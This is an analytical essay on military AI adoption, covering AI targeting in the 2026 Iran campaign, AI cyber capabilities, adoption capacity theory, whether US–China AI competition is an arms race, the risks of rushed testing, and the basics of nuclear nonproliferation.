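Distance, available aircraft and the size of the enemy plainly matter a great deal to how many targets a military can strike each day, even if it has AI. Israel was using an AI system called the Gospel to find targets in Gaza from 2023, but its later pace ranged from 1,600 targets on the first day against neighbouring Lebanon to an average of 75 a day against distant Iran. The American command responsible for the Middle East was already using Maven in 2024, yet it averaged about 20 targets a day in Yemen the following year. AI seems to have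 removed one limit, the shortage of worthwhile targets. According to the Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, the Israeli air force used to run out of them when it struck 100 to 200 a day.

The Pentagon has published more about how much its staff used Maven than about what they got from it. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that use on classified networks rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. At one point daily use was about 20 billion tokens, the small fragments of text that a language model reads or writes. The department declined to give specific examples of the results.

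One of the more persuasive claims for AI is defensive. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits it with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. This is a commander's statement, not a published measurement. If it is roughly right, an air force without such a system would lose crews that a rival would save, a much more concrete disadvantage than producing target lists more slowly.

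### Thirteen thousand strikes and an open question

The campaign, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026, counts against the view that better AI wins wars. In *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Scharre (2026) reports that the United States dominated the skies and made over 13,000 strikes. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including an E-3 early-warning plane worth $300 million. The Iranian government survived and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre concludes that the United States did not achieve its objectives.

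Cooper disagrees. According to The Washington Institute, he says American forces met their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Cooper is counting damage to Iranian forces, whereas Scharre is looking at what that damage achieved. Later events support Scharre's view. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

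Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, blames leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A president cannot use a ranking of targets to judge whether destroying them will make a government give in. Steckler compares this with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was an infamously poor measure of success.

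AI also helped most with targeting, which the United States already did very well, while its shortage was of interceptors. Scharre estimates that American forces used about half of their Patriot interceptor missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of their THAAD interceptors, which are designed to stop ballistic missiles. A Patriot costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so stopping a drone with a Patriot means spending more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Faster targeting doesn't help with this unless it destroys the drones before launch. Iran did not need to match American AI to do damage with large numbers of fairly cheap weapons.

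One war can show only so much, and nobody knows how this campaign would have gone without Maven. Iran also suffered terrible losses, including the death of its supreme leader on the first day, and other governments might reasonably decide that they never want to be in its position. But Iran suffered most of those losses because it could not keep American and Israeli aircraft out, and a better language model would not have fixed that. A war between two well-matched air forces could turn out differently, because saving a few minutes might then decide who shoots first.

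Faster targeting can also endanger civilians. On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 175, most of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that at 500 targets a day, staff had less than three minutes for each. That assumes they considered targets one at a time, and several teams working at once would have had longer. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, makes the stronger point that, in his experience, these deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same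 mistakes faster.

### Breaking into computers

The published evidence on cyber operations comes mostly from tests and companies repairing their own software. To break into a system, an attacker must find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two steps separately.

The improvement on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos used 18 of 21 bugs in the core of an operating system to crash the machine. It also wrote eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Britain's AI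 Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take human professionals days.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but some of that increase may reflect more searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the purpose. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run other AI tools on it, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain is unclear, and that the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

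IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* disagrees, calling the discovery of unknown flaws the model's most significant advance. Palo Alto Networks' results seem to support this view. The security company told reporters that it found 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But it used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos alone. Epoch AI's caution seems better founded because it accounts for the extra spending.

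For a military, the exploits matter more. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired. If an attacker can turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit in hours, a defender who takes weeks to install updates is highly vulnerable. This is probably the best evidence that falling behind by a few months can hurt. Part of the remedy is installing updates faster, which requires staff to test each one and shut systems down to install it. A defence ministry that is slow at this will stay exposed even if it has the best model.

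### Why access is not power

Horowitz developed a theory about this problem, which he calls *adoption capacity theory*. It holds that the spread of a new way of fighting, and its effect on the balance of power, depends on how much money and organisational change it demands. *Adoption capacity* is a military's ability to meet those demands. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* applies the theory to AI through three considerations:

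- **Cost.** The more each unit of hardware costs, the fewer militaries can afford it.
- **Origin.** Technology with commercial uses spreads faster than purely military technology, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy it.
- **Disruption.** Adoption is harder if it changes what a military thinks its main job is, or threatens the standing of its most prestigious people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

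The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was also the best in the world at using battleships, so its admirals saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realised that carriers could launch planes to attack the enemy directly. Scharre instead blames Britain's decision to give the Royal Air Force, rather than the navy, control of naval aviation. In both accounts, Britain had the ships and some of the best aircraft technology, but its institutions kept it from making full use of them.

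In the Battle of France in 1940, a more extreme case, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to use them together. Scharre also cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the average gap between the two sides' technology was under three years. If most wars are fairly even in equipment, skill in using it can matter more.

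The theory may explain too much, because one could blame any failure to adopt a technology on a lack of capacity. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture run this risk, since an organisation's openness is hard to measure before it has tried to change. But in his 2018 article he made predictions that later events could test. He wrote that Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone video threatens nobody's career. He expected more resistance to swarms of cheap machines that would displace crewed aircraft. Eight years later, Maven has spread across the American military, and the Pentagon is still struggling to buy cheap drones in large numbers.

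### Fast-spreading AI and AI that rewards the leader

Horowitz bases two scenarios on the theory. In the first, military AI stays close to civilian products and spreads fast. In the second, it depends on defence research and gives the leader a lasting advantage. The contest in the first scenario resembles the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals, which had many participants, more than the race to the moon between two governments. Militaries have systems of similar quality, so they compete on numbers and on how well they organise their forces.

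An algorithm that coordinates an entire military operation could give the leading country an advantage because it has little in common with commercial products. It may depend on classified information, and it has to withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Rivals could copy it only through espionage or by studying its behavior from the outside. Competition would then stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz thinks states would feel pressure to compete whether AI spreads slowly, which makes them fear being shut out, or quickly, which forces them to move fast just to keep up.

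Much of the recent evidence fits the fast-spreading scenario. Claude is a commercial product. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Jetson processors from the American company Nvidia, which Russia gets through grey-market suppliers. Scharre expects China's military to have models as capable as America's within a few months, partly because anyone can now download strong models. Technology has also spread from the weaker side to the stronger one, as with the American LUCAS attack drone, which is a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, has perhaps fifteen employees. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drones were flying in combat less than a year later.

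Maven, however, partly fits Horowitz's scenario that favours the leader. By 2024 its Middle East version drew on 179 data sources, many of them from satellites and aircraft that few countries own. The programme had been running since 2017, and it works on classified networks where installing even a commercial model takes a lot of effort. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said he could not easily replace it. A rival that obtained Claude would have only one component of this system. Horowitz's scenarios therefore describe parts of a system better than they describe military AI as a whole, because the model spreads much more quickly than the data, secure networks and trained staff around it.

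American forces have also used these tools in combat. In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, Horowitz calls operational experience one of the biggest differences between the American and Chinese militaries. Feldstein thought that replacing Claude with a comparable model would cause some disruption, but that the Pentagon could still achieve its overall aims. If he is right, which model a military has matters much less than whether it knows how to use one.

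### The American barriers

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles inside the American military into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and the need for human approval. He uses autonomous drones as his case study and draws on interviews and his own service.

One of Steckler's examples closely resembles the story of the carrier. In Iraq in 2006, an army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the army tried to build on this by pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Officers treated it as an extra pair of eyes for helicopter pilots, much as British admirals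 had treated aircraft as spotters for battleships. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went into combat. The army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its dedication to pairing Apaches with drones.

Buying new drones has been just as difficult. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. A committee of the armed services chose them, and officials involved told Steckler that the uniformed officers making the decisions may have lacked the technical knowledge. Money was not the main obstacle, as adoption capacity theory would predict for a rich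 military with settled habits.

Even software can go unused when the people meant to use it do not trust it. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. This complicates the case for speed in Hegseth's January memorandum, which listed testing among the obstacles to remove. In May 2025 the Pentagon had already ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 per cent. Steckler wants faster and better testing, but he thinks gutting it could discourage adoption, because soldiers will avoid tools that nobody has shown to be reliable.

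The outlook for adoption is better for software than for drones. Scharre reports that the Pentagon has made language models available to three million people, and that more than a million have used them. The same January memorandum is also meant to force good ideas to spread. It gave every military department and major command 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the Pentagon's seven leading ones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*. They may not finish those projects, and the institute considers enforcement the plan's hardest problem. Steckler says that autonomous drones are among the most difficult cases, so his findings probably overstate how hard it will be to adopt a planning tool.

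Steckler thinks a major war would remove most of these barriers, but perhaps too late. Factories, training courses and new tactics all take time to develop. That delay is a better argument for starting early than the fear that a rival will invent something first.

### China and Ukraine as adopters

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is buying AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) cites a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes are the core suppliers, and a growing number of newer firms also win contracts. FPRI concludes that China has built a system for moving civilian technology into military use at scale.

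However, contract notices record purchases, and a brigade can own a system for years without using it well. Ruzic, who thinks China combines Western technology with Russian speed, concedes that China's internal processes are opaque and that he relies on inference. There is little reason to assume that the PLA will find AI easy to use well. It has far less recent combat experience than the American military, and Horowitz observed in 2018 that the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to get good at them.

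Some Chinese officers seem to have thought hard about American weaknesses. Ruzic describes two articles in the PLA's newspaper in which Wang Ronghui sets out a theory of "dissipative warfare", meant to push an enemy's military, politics and economy into disorder. In Ruzic's reading, the theory treats the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to exploit. The articles don't show that the PLA can do this in the field, but they could make American officers more nervous about every delay.

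Ukraine has shown how quickly a military can change when it has to. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years. It can now take as little as two weeks. Engineers work close to the fighting units and send out software updates under fire. When Steckler asked a soldier about equipment that fails, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Dropping equipment that easily makes much more sense for a cheap drone than for a fighter jet.

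Ukraine was far slower to adopt expensive hardware. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16 fighters. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. The contrast fits Horowitz's theory well, because both cases involved Ukrainian pilots, the same government and the same urgency, but equipment of different complexity. Senior Ukrainian commanders at first resisted even cheap drones, which they thought too crude.

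Ruzic argues that scarcity makes militaries better at this, since it forces them to care about cost and speed. His evidence for Russia relies heavily on the Lancet drone and its unverified hit rate. He is more convincing when he says other countries cannot simply copy Ukraine, because its system depends on a threat to national survival. Ukraine also pays much lower wages than the United States and uses Chinese parts that American rules keep out of weapons.

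### Smaller states and armed groups

Cheap precision weapons have helped weaker sides more than any advance in language models has. Foreign Policy's *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (2026) describes a soldier in a trench using a commercial drone with a $500 payload to disable a $5 million tank. Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. In both examples, the advantage came mainly from the weapons' low price and their numbers, with some help from software.

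AI appeals particularly to rich countries with small populations. Horowitz names Australia, Canada and many European countries, which struggle to recruit soldiers. Singapore and Israel have also invested in it. Countries that cannot build military AI themselves can use an ally's. The Washington Institute reports that American forces used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, and that the United States has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. A state that relies on an ally's AI gains capability, but it depends on the ally to keep supplying the data.

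Scharre forecasts that armed groups will also get much of this technology, including drones that can hit a target after losing their radio link. Adoption capacity theory partly supports this forecast, because guidance modules are cheap, come from commercial technology and do not threaten anyone's career in a militia. Hacking tools may spread in a similar way. Axios reported in June that some openly available models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos, although early users of the strongest models found that they still needed skilled people to direct the work.

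A system like Maven is much further out of reach for such groups. A militia could download a language model and ask it to plan an attack, but the militia would have no satellites or fleet of surveillance aircraft to supply the model with data, and few long-range weapons to strike the targets it identified.

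## Whether the competition is an arms race

Most political scientists would not call a military's routine purchases of new equipment an arms race. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The growth must come from their military rivalry rather than from domestic causes. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, and each country's foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on those of the others.

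Wallace quantified "abnormal" growth. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent and in less than four at 20 per cent. The classic cases are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, but rapid growth is a common criterion.

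Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence, but AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. Wallace's threshold is a growth rate rather than a share of the budget, but even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent.

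### Counting again in 2026

In spring 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1,450 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists three items with AI in their names. The largest is $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly computing centres. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $0.5 billion is for the leading projects in Hegseth's January strategy. Together they come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the request. The total is nearly ten times Bloomberg's dollar figure, and the share is about five times as large.

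Other ways of counting give very different totals. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers only the procurement budget, which lists the infrastructure programme at $4.2 billion. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined, including the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon also requested $53.6 billion for its "Drone Dominance" drone programme, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

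| What is in the count | Billions of dollars | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in the procurement budget only | 4.2 | 0.3% |
| The three lines with AI in their names | 48.9 | 3.4% |
| AI plus joint command and control | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| The three AI lines plus Drone Dominance | 102.5 | 7.1% |
| All of those plus other autonomous and remote systems | 123.1 | 8.5% |

The drone money is the hardest to classify. Only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", meaning machines that work together. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against drones, $13.5 billion is for logistics, and $16.9 billion is for buying uncrewed vehicles and boats. Humans may steer many of these vehicles and boats by remote control, in which case they contain little AI, so counting all the drone money as AI spending could overstate the total. Counting only budget lines with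 AI in their names would understate it, because that leaves out software inside a fighter jet or a satellite programme. In an interview published in December 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the Pentagon has no good internal figure for its AI spending.

The $46 billion is also meant to last several years. If the department spent it evenly over five years, for example, the three AI lines would total about $12 billion a year. That is 0.8 per cent of a budget this size, close to the share that Scharre called too small in 2021. The comparison is rough because the old figure covered research, while the new one is mostly for buildings and chips.

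The Pentagon advertised its request as an increase of about 42 per cent, four times the threshold in Wallace's own test, which is based on growth. That implies a budget of about $1,020 billion the year before, so the $102.5 billion for AI and drones would have added ten percentage points of growth on its own. Most of that $102.5 billion appears to be new money. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had $225 million in its first year and that the department requested $54.6 billion for its second. If Congress had approved all this, it would have been hard to keep arguing that AI was too small a part of the budget to matter.

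Congress looks unlikely to provide the $102.5 billion. All of it is in a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, calls the full request a long shot. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. It offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That $3 billion is 13 times the group's previous funding and about an eighteenth of what the Pentagon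 wanted for it.

Without the package, the Pentagon's request is about $1,100 billion, roughly 8 per cent more than the year before, and less than that after inflation. This is a large increase but below Wallace's threshold. Rivalry with China also explains only part of the increase. Rogers said that any smaller package would have to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", and neither country is close to being America's equal. The original $350 billion included $36 billion for barracks, housing and other improvements to service members' lives. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the committee's proposed budget at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

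China's side of the competition is harder to measure. Beijing announced a 7.2 per cent rise in its defence budget for 2025, which again falls between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold, but official Chinese figures leave out some military spending. CSET's count of 2,857 AI contract notices shows that the Chinese military is buying AI, but the count does not include the contracts' value or share of the budget.

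By Wallace's test, Scharre's conclusion that the competition is not an arms race still holds, but less clearly than in 2021. Back then, no plausible way of counting could have made AI a major cause of growth in the American defense budget. Now, whether AI is a major cause depends on which budget lines one counts and on what Congress does with one bill.

### What a spending test can miss

A major military effort can take a small share of the budget. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, when the United States was spending more than a third of its GDP on the war. The project was therefore only about 1 per cent of military spending. In his interview, Scharre cites almost the same share for AI and says, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." The F-35 does get more money, as he says, but a government can badly want something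 that costs little compared with an army's wages and fuel.

Software makes an arms race even harder to detect from military budgets because copies are so cheap. Two armies could compete intensely over guidance software for years without it being visible in either budget. Fitting a $300 guidance module to each of the roughly four million drones that Ukraine builds in a year would cost $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget request.

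A military can also pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the reconciliation funding failed, the department could trade some of its most sophisticated weapons for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Total spending would then stay flat while the force changed quickly. This would not be an arms race by Wallace's definition, though Chinese commanders might still see it as one.

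Scharre allows for another sense of the term, from biology, in which predator and prey drive each other to evolve better claws and thicker armour, with neither gaining in the end. He thinks the competition to automate and speed up combat could go the same way. This sense of the term does not require any country's budget to grow by 10 per cent, and it fits the jamming war in Ukraine, where jammers led to onboard guidance and fibre-optic cables.

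### What critics object to, and the replies

Some critics object to the word "arms" in "arms race". Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote in 2019 that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and Scharre agrees that AI is not itself a weapon. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. The objection is valid for broad claims about AI, but not for claims about attack drones, which are weapons.

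Lewis also asks how anyone would know who was ahead. Naval planners in 1910 could compare fleets by counting battleships, but AI has so many statistics, from research spending to business adoption, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". He would look at companies' revenue and market share, but these measure commercial success, and a general could have learned very little from them about Ukraine's drone units.

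Other critics object to the word "race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line and military AI has none. The White House's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, which largely ended when Americans landed on the moon. They argue that an AI race could end that way only if the winner used its lead to disable the loser permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want officials to say so if this is what they mean by "winning".

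They add that developing AI faster can help the rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that got better answers by doing more computation before it replied. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the idea worked, and competitors shifted their own work towards it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also did more computation before replying.

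The objection that AI competition has no finish line is a good answer to the Action Plan but a poor one to Wallace, whose definition of an arms race does not include a finish line. The British and German naval build-up had none either, and each year's battleships made the previous year's less useful. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a race that one side wins with a build-up in which each side's additions prompt the other to add more. A person can reject the first description of AI competition and still worry about the second.

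Arbel and Tokson consider the possibility that an AI system that could improve itself might extend its maker's lead faster than others could catch up. They doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would run short. They may be right, but a lead would only have to last long enough for somebody to use it. They also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but reply that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. This argument gives states a reason not to race, but it does not show that nobody is racing.

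Scharre prefers the phrase "adoption competition". He thinks both countries will have roughly the same technology, with their leading laboratories six to twelve months apart. If the American military is five years behind those laboratories, or maybe ten, a lead of one year "means nothing", and the important question is which military learns to use AI first. The argument depends on the length of that delay, because a laboratory's lead matters more when the military adopts its technology sooner. The delay varies widely between systems. Five years sounds about right for cheap drones, given the Pentagon's trouble buying them. It looks much too long for language models, since American forces were using a commercial one in combat by early 2026.

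Some people who think the race is real want it stopped. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, says the United States, China and others are "actively racing" and that this has contributed to record military spending. He cites growing fleets of uncrewed vehicles, Chinese four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, and an American start-up that aims to build 50,000 humanoid robots by 2027. These are signs of a build-up, though one is a company's goal and another appeared at an exercise. Quaranto does not say how much of the record spending is due to AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere, "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". He is talking about national power as a whole, so his claim supports the case for an economic race more than the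 case for an arms race.

### Two mistaken races

Governments have misjudged arms races before, when the weapons were easier to count. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two cases.

In the first, scientists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans kept racing after Germany had dropped out. Soviet spies stole some of their work, which brought forward the Soviet bomb.

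The Bulletin still judges that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew in 1942. Even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a terrible prospect, and only better intelligence could have changed the calculation. A government can therefore be wrong about a rival and still act reasonably. It is less clear whether it will notice its mistake once thousands of people have jobs in the programme.

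The "missile gap" was a less forgivable mistake. In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might be able to launch a successful first strike. In June 1961 the official American intelligence estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear adviser to the government, later wrote that the true number that year was four, all at one site. The United States had about 40, ten times as many.

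The army and navy had doubted the high estimates, but others sidelined them, and officials kept the real figure secret for years. Meanwhile the United States rushed to build its own missiles. The Bulletin argues that this hastened today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

A rival's AI capabilities would be even easier to misjudge than its missile strength, because four missiles at a known site are at least visible. Scharre asked Rodriguez, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, how a country could tell whether its swarming algorithm was better than the enemy's without going to war. Missy Cummings, an AI expert whom the Bulletin quotes, warns that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily. Its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match an advance that does not exist.

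A later alarm could still be right, even though these two were false. The same article dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap with China, arguing that America and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. Four years later, American officials were worrying that their country's lead was only roughly six months. China was still behind, but much closer than a reader of the article would have expected.

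### Who gains from race talk

Describing AI competition as a race helps people who want funding or fewer rules. Lewis thinks declarations of an arms race are usually political tools for demanding more spending, criticising whoever is in office, or calling for measures to reduce danger. Arbel and Tokson give examples of the race argument being used against regulation. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that differing state laws would slow the country down, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case against European-style rules.

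A ban on state laws would mostly affect civilian products. A Colorado rule about chatbots or hiring software seems unlikely to harm the United States militarily, but the word "race" let the lobbyists imply that it would without explaining how. Arms-control campaigners also benefit from the word, since an arms race sounds like something a treaty should stop.

None of this shows what China is building. Companies that sell AI would warn about China whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings are weak evidence either way. Talk of a race also has limits as a way to raise money. The Pentagon justified part of its AI request as needed to "stay ahead of our adversaries", but members of the president's own party still balked at the bill.

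Arbel and Tokson worry more that believing in an arms race could create one. A slogan or a mistaken belief would be enough to set off the security dilemma, because Beijing would respond to American spending and Washington would take the response as proof of a race. The missile gap fits this pattern, since the mistaken belief in it was followed by a real American build-up.

### Testing under time pressure

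Scharre's main worry is that a military that thinks it is in a race may put AI systems into service before testing them enough to know how they fail. Partly for this reason, he urged governments in 2021 to stop claiming there is an AI arms race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, whose managers skipped about two-thirds of the planned tests of the effect that later caused a fatal crash. The Pentagon continued the program despite four crashes during development that killed 30 people.

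The Osprey is limited evidence about arms races because the rush came from a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better tiltrotor aircraft. It does show that schedule pressure can lead a military to skip tests even when lives plainly depend on them. Fear of China would add to that pressure, possibly more than a funding deadline does, since a manager could not ask China for more time the way he can ask Congress.

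Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would close a civilian company. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders accept some of this risk in order to train and to use new equipment. Scharre adds that an organisation in a hurry may also deceive itself about the danger, as scholars have argued NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

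Methods for testing AI are immature. In 2019 a study that Congress had ordered from the research organisation RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". An engineer on the Osprey at least knew which 70 tests the programme had skipped, but engineers may not know which tests to run on a system that learns from data, which makes it easier to cut tests without anyone noticing.

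Hegseth's January memorandum, which counts testing among the "blockers", is the most direct evidence that belief in a race can weaken testing. But the Pentagon had ordered deep cuts to its testing office eight months earlier, so the belief may have served partly to justify what officials already wanted to do. Showing real harm would require an example of an AI system that failed in a way the missing tests would have caught.

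Chinese forces may be under the same pressure. The Chinese officers Scharre has met are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. But he fears that their military will take more risks because it feels behind, or because an order from Xi Jinping matters more to it than a drone's failure rate. When American officials announce that the United States is winning a race, they give those officers another reason to hurry.

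## How the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles is held back

Governments have contained nuclear weapons better than ballistic missiles. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first test, while about thirty have ballistic missiles, as do some armed groups. People who argue that nobody can contain AI often compare it with both technologies as if governments had contained them equally well.

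### The material a bomb needs

A nuclear bomb needs *fissile material*, whose atoms split when hit by slow neutrons, releasing more neutrons that can split further atoms. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. A state can't simply dig up either one, because natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, with nearly all the rest uranium-238, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

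To get material for a nuclear bomb, a state can *enrich* uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Or it can run uranium through a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then *reprocess* the spent fuel to separate out the plutonium. Knowledge of how to build the rest of the bomb spread early, so controls concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

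Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful nuclear work is clearly distinct from military work, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The United States has energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

The line is less clear for a country with its own enrichment plant. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To make ordinary reactor fuel, at about 4 per cent, the plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other 993. To reach 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, it has to remove fewer than 170 more. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons.

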